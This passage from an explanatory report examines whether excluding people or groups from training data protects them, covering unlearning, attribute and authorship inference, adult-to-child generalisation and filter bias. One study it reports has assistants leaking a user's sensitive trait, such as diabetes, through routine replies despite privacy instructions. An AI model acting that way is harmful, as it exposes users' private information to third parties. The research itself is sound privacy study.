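The relatives are non-viral proteins whose sequences closely resemble viral ones, which makes them correlated data. There were about 1.9 million of them, more than four times the number of viral proteins.

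The researchers trained models at five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters. In one test, the models ranked small changes to a protein by their effect, and each model's score was how well its ranking agreed with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none). For viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. It rose by only 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins, which is 36% of the unfiltered models' gain (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). For all other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

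Excluding viral proteins from training prevented most of the improvement that larger models would otherwise have shown on them, with almost no loss in performance elsewhere. But larger filtered models still judged viral proteins better than smaller filtered models did, though none had trained on any. They must have learned something from other organisms that also holds for viruses.

The models behind the 36% had trained on the relatives, so part of that gain may have come from them. Another test, predicting hidden parts of a sequence, gives some idea of what broader removal adds. For models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but reduced accuracy on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The widest filter extended removal from human viruses to all viruses as well as to the relatives, so removing the relatives alone probably had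 an even smaller effect. Broader filtering made more difference in larger models. Removing the relatives barely harmed prediction of other proteins.

Data about neighboring groups was also a poor substitute for a group's own data. When Maiwald and colleagues left out only some families of viruses, the models' predictions for the remaining families barely changed. They conclude that the models learned about each family mainly from that family's own data. About three quarters of the largest filtered model's decline in sequence prediction came from the one family on which the unfiltered models performed best. Deleting the documents behind trivia questions also reduced performance most where the original model had performed best.

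The researchers trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also stopped training much earlier than is usual for such models, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing. The results are hard to apply to people mainly because it is hard to define what counts as a relative. A computer can measure how closely two proteins match, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a stranger's blog reveals about someone.

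### Deleting a fact and whatever implies it

Research on unlearning asks a narrower question, which is whether a deleted fact follows from facts that the model retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call it *deep unlearning* when the fact no longer follows. In symbols, a method that removes a set of facts U from a model's knowledge K has deeply unlearned the fact k if

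k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

K \ U is the set of remaining facts, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω is everything that follows from K \ U by R.

In their example, a model has to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. It still knows two other facts:

- Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.

Together these imply the deleted fact, so the developer has to remove one of them too. Suppose the model also stores the facts that Camila has a daughter, Nora, and that Nora is Wyatt's sister. This second pair also implies the deleted fact, so the developer has to remove one fact from each pair. There are four ways to do so, and each removes two facts that nobody asked to delete.

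When applied to real people, these rules usually produce strong guesses rather than proofs, because some families don't fit them. For example, Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, in which case the conclusion is false.

Wu and colleagues built a test from 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. They tried four unlearning methods on four language models. The methods could remove the target fact, but they either left enough related facts to deduce it or removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

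Deep unlearning is a stricter standard than retraining from scratch. If a developer deletes every document that calls Wyatt Camila's child and retrains, the new model can still learn about both people's ties to Xavier. This fully meets the usual standard for removal, because the deleted documents no longer influence the model, but it fails the standard of deep unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) similarly requires that no chain of questions can recover a deleted fact.

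Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used several methods to make two open models each unlearn 200 real facts drawn from an encyclopedic database. Then they collected the related facts that each model still held with confidence and gave them to a stronger model, which rated from 0 to 5 how easily someone could infer the unlearned fact. If the rating fell from 5 before unlearning to 2 afterward, the method scored 60%. In most cases the scores were at least 20% lower than when the researchers asked only about the unlearned fact.

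One deleted fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer had high confidence in this fact, but it still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and still identified that company as the building's owner. The stronger model inferred the deleted fact from these two. That is a reasonable guess, but a firm can be known for its work with a property company without having designed every building the company owns. The rating therefore measures what a clever attacker might suspect, not whether the unlearned model would draw the conclusion itself. The experiments with Russ and Hay suggest that it often wouldn't without writing out the steps.

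Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to break the chains of facts from which a model can rebuild a removed fact, without deleting everything around them. Their test facts came from the Harry Potter books. After a model loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it may still be able to rebuild it from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The researchers searched each model for chains leading to the target fact, then chose a *minimum cut*, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain they found. A fact had more weight if the model's confidence in it was higher.

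They scored each chain by its weakest fact:

score = 1 − (confidence after unlearning / confidence before)

A chain scored 1 if the model got any fact in it wrong. The table shows results for one unlearning method on two recent open models, each with 100 facts to forget. The other columns give the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Qwen3.5: chains broken | Qwen3.5: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4: chains broken | Gemma 4: nearby answers unchanged |
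|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains but also ruined much of the model's related knowledge. The minimum cut was a better compromise, though on Gemma 4 it left many chains partly intact. On Qwen3.5, the average score across methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of the chains for the additional targets.

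A developer who excludes a group faces the same choice on a larger scale. Removing only the statements about its members leaves related facts from which a model could infer what was removed. Removing those facts too takes away information about the members' relatives, employers and towns. The researchers could trace the Weasleys' family tree by searching all seven Harry Potter books, but nobody has a complete record of a private person's connections.

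### Why filtering costs larger models more although they infer more

The gap between filtered and unfiltered protein models widened with size, as it did when Rathi and Radford left out medicine. This suggests that exclusion becomes more effective as models grow. But GPT-4 identified cities better than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o could match replies to chatbots while its smaller version couldn't. These results suggest that larger models will rebuild more of what a developer leaves out.

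The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can widen with model size even as the filtered model improves, because both scores rise. In the protein test, the filtered model's score rose by 0.071 and the unfiltered model's by 0.196. The larger filtered model inferred more than the smaller one, but the unfiltered model gained even more by learning from the viral proteins themselves.

The gap may not keep widening, either. The table gives invented scores on a test about an excluded group, where guessing scores 20%.

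| Model | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gap in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 25% | 5 | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 20 | 50% |
| Large | 90% | 55% | 35 | 50% |
| Very large | 95% | 80% | 15 | 20% |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grows sevenfold from the small model size to the large one, even though the share of data removed stays the same. At larger sizes, the unfiltered model has no questions left to improve on, and the filtered model catches up. Tests that stopped at the large size would have shown only a widening gap.

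The information bound limits the filtered model to recovering facts that can be inferred from the remaining data. A bank account number that appears only in the excluded documents will stay missing however large the model is. Someone's native language can be inferred fairly reliably from where they live, so a large filtered model may infer it easily even if a small one can't.

The evidence that larger models infer more is also mixed. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) taught models an invented classification and measured how readily they extended a property from some of its members to others. Models that had trained longer beforehand did this more readily, but among models trained on the same amount of new data, larger ones did it less readily.

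Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, found something similar with models trained from scratch on lists of facts with some missing. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, a model could fill in that A is C's grandfather. On a real database of 310,116 facts, larger models always fit the training data better, but beyond a certain size they were no better at filling in missing facts. With long training they became worse, because they overfitted the facts they had. Stopping training early could prevent this.

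The best model size grew with the complexity of the data. Wang, Tan and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 125 parameters for each bit of information it has to reason over, far more than it needs to memorize a bit. The web is much more complex than their lists, so models trained on it may still be small enough to benefit from more parameters. Commercial developers also tend to increase the training data along with the model, and more training strengthened inference in *Latent Taxonomies*. Larger commercial models probably infer more, but the added parameters may not be the reason.

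### An experiment on people

Results from proteins and invented chains of facts can't show which trend dominates for a human population. An experiment could start with invented people, as *Hubble* did, but give them families, neighbors and jobs that depend on one another. A researcher would add documents about these people to ordinary training text and train one set of models on all of it. A second set would train without the documents about one category of people, such as the members of a fictitious religious minority. A third would also train without the documents about those members' relatives and neighbors.

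Each excluded person would have several kinds of facts:

- an identification number unrelated to anything else
- a parent whom a reader could deduce from relatives' documents
- an occupation that is common in their family and town
- membership of the minority itself

The researcher would train each version at five or more model sizes, with several runs per size, once with a fixed amount of data and once with data that grows with the model. They would need to run every test both with and without written reasoning. The baseline for the occupation and the membership should be imputation.

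The main result is the share of knowledge removed at each model size, rather than the gap in points. For the identification number, this share should stay near 100%. If the share falls with size for parents and occupations, larger models are recovering more of the missing facts, and exclusion will protect people less over time. If it rises, the pattern seen with proteins extends to people. Comparing the second and third sets of models would show how much of the remaining knowledge comes from relatives and neighbors, which the published comparisons between protein filters leave unclear.

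Experiments with invented people can't measure how many facts about a real person could be deduced from the remaining data. To measure that, the researcher could repeat the exclusion with a real group whose details are already public, such as one country's professional athletes. Match reports and family interviews would mention the athletes in ways no researcher had planned, and finding all those mentions would be most of the work.

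## What a model infers about people unlike those it was trained on

A model can infer facts about someone from evidence that a user supplies in the prompt, such as the person's forum posts, photo or medical scan. The model only needs to have learned how to read such evidence, and it can learn that from other people's data.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The inference required some knowledge of Melbourne's roads but no prior knowledge of the commuter.

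### Guessing traits from posts, photos and files

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They read each profile and recorded what they could work out about eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers found almost no sign that the models had memorized the comments.

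These scores don't apply to every Reddit user, because the researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal such traits and scored only the answers they were fairly sure of. Imputation alone would also get some answers right. The biggest change was that GPT-4 needed about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human readers did.

After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that masks names, places, dates and ages, GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. Masking worked best where people had stated a trait outright and did little where a reader had to infer it from slang or context.

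A model can infer a person's traits without reading anything the person wrote. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini models guessed Australians' traits from the advertisements a platform had shown them. One Gemini model picked the right age group 41% of the time, while always guessing the most common group would have been right 21% of the time. Photos can allow more precise inferences, and *GEO-Detective* (2025) cites earlier work in which models inferred people's home addresses from everyday pictures.

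Larger models tend to infer facts about people more accurately. In Staab and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) also found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but this pattern did not hold across families.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, September 2026) tested whether employers can hide applicants' backgrounds by removing identifying details from résumés. Chen and Xiao wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section about community work, activities and interests. One version was neutral, and the others hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Earlier research had traced guesses about applicants' backgrounds mainly to the languages they listed, so every résumé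 listed only English.

Nine open models had to name the applicant's background or answer that they couldn't determine it. On average, they identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. With explicit cues, every model was right every time. With the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Always naming the same group would have scored 20%, so the best model was detecting the faint cues, while the worst scored below that baseline.

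Chen and Xiao wrote the hints themselves, so the average is weak evidence of how much a model can infer from an ordinary résumé. They also found no detectable effect on which applicants the models shortlisted. A model may be able to infer someone's background without using it in a hiring decision.

Staab et al. and Chen and Xiao used models whose developers had not excluded the data of the groups in question, so their results show what models can infer about individuals but not how excluding a group's data affects that ability.

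An assistant with access to its user's files can also reveal traits to other people. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants the stored memories of invented users, including three records that pointed to one sensitive trait. The assistants then answered routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. In one example, the assistant asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, so a travel coordinator could guess that the user had diabetes.

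To measure whether replies revealed a sensitive trait, the researchers had a second model read only the message and the reply and make three guesses at the trait. They subtracted its success rate on replies written without the sensitive records to correct for lucky guesses. They sampled five replies per case and counted a leak if any of them revealed the trait. With instructions to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the second model could infer it in 16% to 25%. Opting out of training wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the information came from the user's stored memories, and neither would an output filter that looks for the word "diabetes".

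### Naming the writer

Naming the person who wrote a text, by contrast, depends heavily on whether the model already knows the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. They used about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

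The researchers separately gave the model each reviewer's name alone and asked how well it knew that person. It had identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with no such posts.

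This supports the case for exclusion. If a developer left out everything by and about a person, the model would have no name to attach to their writing. But Desai and colleagues compared well-known writers with obscure ones without removing anyone from the training data, so their results can't show how much a well-known writer would gain by opting out.

An opt-out would also leave what other people say about the writer's work in the training data. For 34 new papers on language technology, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 53% of the time, compared with 76% when it read the full text and was asked who wrote it. A researcher who opts out still appears in colleagues' papers and reference lists, from which a model can learn who studies what.

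The ability to imitate a writer also seems to depend on exposure. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. The model then tried to identify whom the comments imitated. It succeeded for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had also recognized from real comments, but for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor had recognized. Because the same model wrote and identified the imitations, human readers might judge them differently.

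Excluding a pseudonymous writer's posts may keep a model from naming the writer, but the model may still be able to guess their age, sex and city. Those guesses can still lead to a name. Staab and colleagues cite research showing that a few details, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to uniquely identify half of the US population. A chatbot with web search can also look up information missing from its training data. Mireshghallah and Li show a chatbot finding the name of a person's cat in an online comment, the kind of detail websites ask for in security questions.

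### Trained on adults, tested on children

The closest real cases to excluding a whole category of people are systems trained mostly on data from adults and then used on children. Developers usually train them this way because children's data is scarce, not because they chose to exclude it.

Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, further trained eight existing image models on adults' chest X-rays to recognize five labels, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. They then tested the models on X-rays of other adults and of children. The score is the chance that a model ranks an X-ray with a given label above one without it, averaged over the labels. Guessing would score 50%.

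The table shows four of the models when the researchers trained only a final layer and left the rest unchanged.

| Ready-made model | What it had learned from | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 92.3% | 79.2% |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 92.0% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary pictures | 83.4% | 57.2% |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 80.7% | 39.2% |

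The best models ranked about 8% of pairs in the wrong order for adults and 21% for children, which is still far better than guessing. BioViL-T scored below 50% on children, so what it had learned from adults was misleading. Training all of BioViL-T on the same adult X-rays raised its score on children to 68.2%, while doing the same with MedCLIP lowered its score to 76.5%.

RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same design and size, but RAD-DINO scored 22 points higher on children. Its earlier training on X-rays is a likely explanation, though the researchers can't say for certain. If a developer excludes children only from the last stage of training, the result will therefore probably depend heavily on the model the developer starts with.

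The exclusion may have been incomplete, because the ready-made models may have learned from children's images before the researchers used them. The adults' and children's X-rays also came mainly from different datasets, so some of the drop may be due to differences in equipment or labeling. And because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on children, their results don't show what share of the model's knowledge of children the exclusion removed.

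An earlier study that Inácio and colleagues cite does allow a rough calculation. Tang and colleagues' model scored 0.893 on children's X-rays without any adaptation to children, and 0.963 after they adapted it using children's X-rays without diagnoses attached. With 0.5 as the score for guessing,

share removed = (0.963 − 0.893) / (0.963 − 0.5) ≈ 15%

The true share may be higher, because X-rays with diagnoses would probably have helped more.

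Results for speech recognition are similar. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words for every 100 words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the system adds many extra words. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews studies that measured this rate for both age groups.

| Recordings | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
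| Preschool classrooms, one study | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Preschool classrooms, another study | 12% | 18% |
| American homes | 30–37% | 21–111% |

The classroom studies used Whisper, a speech recognizer from OpenAI. According to *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), Whisper probably learned mainly from adult speech. The paper found markedly more errors on children's speech than on adults', though a larger version of Whisper did better on both. In the home recordings, errors were more common for younger children. Filtering seemed to have a similar effect on image models, whose pictures of children looked older.

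Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, measured how much children's recordings would help. On one collection of children's speech, Whisper had a word error rate of 19.8% before any further training and 8.8% after training on real children's speech. If a useless recognizer gets every word wrong, the calculation is

share removed = (19.8 − 8.8) / (100 − 8.8) ≈ 12%

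The researchers also trained Whisper on artificial speech that imitated particular speakers, using a short clip of each. This cut the error rate to 16.4%, about 30% of the improvement from real recordings. Adding more than about 40 speakers helped little on new recordings. If the clips come from children, a few dozen can make up for part of the missing data, so an exclusion would also have to cover clips used to make artificial data.

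Better use of adult speech can also reduce errors on children's speech. *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* (2025) describes a recognizer trained on adults and tested on children. Using a ready-made speech model directly gave an error rate of 10.65%. Feeding the recognizer the output of a better-chosen internal layer of that model cut the rate to 5.15%, so some of the errors had come from how the system used its data rather than from the lack of children in it.

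Both shares are small compared with the near-total loss on medical exams when Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine. Children use many of the same words as adults, and their lungs show many of the same signs of disease, so adults' data is closely correlated with theirs. The shares also likely underestimate the effect of a full exclusion, since Whisper's training data probably included some children's speech.

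For tasks like speech recognition, leaving children out of the training data does more to make a system unreliable for them than to keep their information private. In Goodarzi and colleagues' test, the model without the extra training made more than twice as many errors as the model with it. A child who depends on speech software would notice the difference, but an eavesdropper could still follow most of the child's conversation.

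Sex or ethnicity would allow a cleaner test than age, because a hospital could use the same equipment and radiologists for everyone. To measure the effect of leaving women out, researchers would train one model on men's scans and another on the same number of scans from both sexes, then test both on women. If the first model had fewer scans, it might do worse for that reason alone. Leaving women out might remove only a small share of what the model knows about pneumonia in women, because pneumonia looks much alike in both sexes, but a large share for a disease that looks different in women.

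### Which mentions of a group survive filtering

What a model learns about a group also depends on which text about that group the developer keeps. Developers routinely filter out toxic or low-quality text, and these filters can affect some groups more than others even when nobody intends to exclude any group.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl web pages. They identified people named in the text and looked up their sex and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" category also includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

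| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men with the same origin, but this changed the overall balance only slightly. Women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering and, by calculation from these figures, 21.2% after filtering with the list of sexual words. The two quality filters at the bottom of the table removed more mentions of men, and the stricter one would raise women's share to 24.7%.

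Filtering changed which women remained in the data more than it changed how many. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters and word lists removed, but it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Whether or not that change is desirable, the model would learn about a different selection of women. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, so private individuals are missing.

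*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited how four training-data filters and three guardrails (models that check prompts and outputs) treat mentions of groups as well as named people. It compared how often each system flagged different groups in 72,659 sentences that at least one of the filters had flagged.

In that set, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men. The guardrails showed the same pattern. The list of slurs flagged slightly fewer sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about people who are not transgender (5.7%).

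The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which leaves out the many sentences that passed every filter. The percentages therefore don't mean that a developer using the list would lose three quarters of all text about transgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One, from a film review, described "the African-American drag queen" as a compelling character. The students kept some text because it represented a group or was someone's own testimony. Two readers are too few to settle what counts as harmful, and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, the result suggests that the filters remove a good deal of ordinary writing about people.

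### Whose account remains

Critics could argue that excluding what members of a group write about themselves leaves a model to learn about them second-hand, from outsiders. This is true almost by definition if the exclusion is complete, but most exclusions are far from complete.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents about a religious minority, 200 written by members and 800 by outsiders.

| What the developer removes | Members' documents left | Outsiders' documents left | Members' share |
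|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Documents by the 10% of members who opt out | 180 | 800 | 18% |
| 10% of members' documents and 5% of outsiders', through a filter | 180 | 760 | 19% |
| Everything that members wrote | 0 | 800 | 0% |

The opt-outs and the uneven filter barely change the balance, assuming that those who opt out write as much as other members. Only the last exclusion removes everything the group's members wrote. That is just a fifth of the documents, so the model might still do well on a test of facts about the religion, even though its training data no longer includes any first-hand description of practicing it.

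The audits don't establish that filters push models in this direction, because they record whom a sentence mentions, not who wrote it. Filters may also remove outsiders' portrayals. In the June 2026 audit, 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans were flagged for containing a word on the list of sexual words. Some may have been written by Central Americans, but others may have been advertisements or pornography by people with no connection to the region. Removing those would make the remaining account less distorted.

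A small study of age shows how models can rely on an outsider's idea of a group. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used three students' handwritten answers to "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The writers were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match each answer to a writer's age and sex.

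Three of the models did about as well as chance, while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude Fable 5. But when the models had to estimate the age without a list of options, the best one got within the allowed margin only a third of the time. Lee suggests that the models treat formal writing as a sign of maturity.

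Lee used only three texts and chose answers that run against the stereotype, so the study can't show how often models make this mistake. The mistake also doesn't prove that the models learned from adults' descriptions of teenagers. Many teenagers do write casually, so a model could learn the same rule from their own posts and misjudge the exceptions. The study also didn't involve excluding any group's data from training.

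Researchers would need to know who wrote each document to test the claim about second-hand knowledge directly. They could then train one model without a group's own writing and another without an equal amount of outsiders' writing about the group. Group members could judge both models' descriptions of their lives without knowing which model wrote each one. If they found the first model's descriptions less accurate, even though both models did equally well on factual questions, that would be good evidence that excluding the group's writing had removed the group's own account but not the facts.
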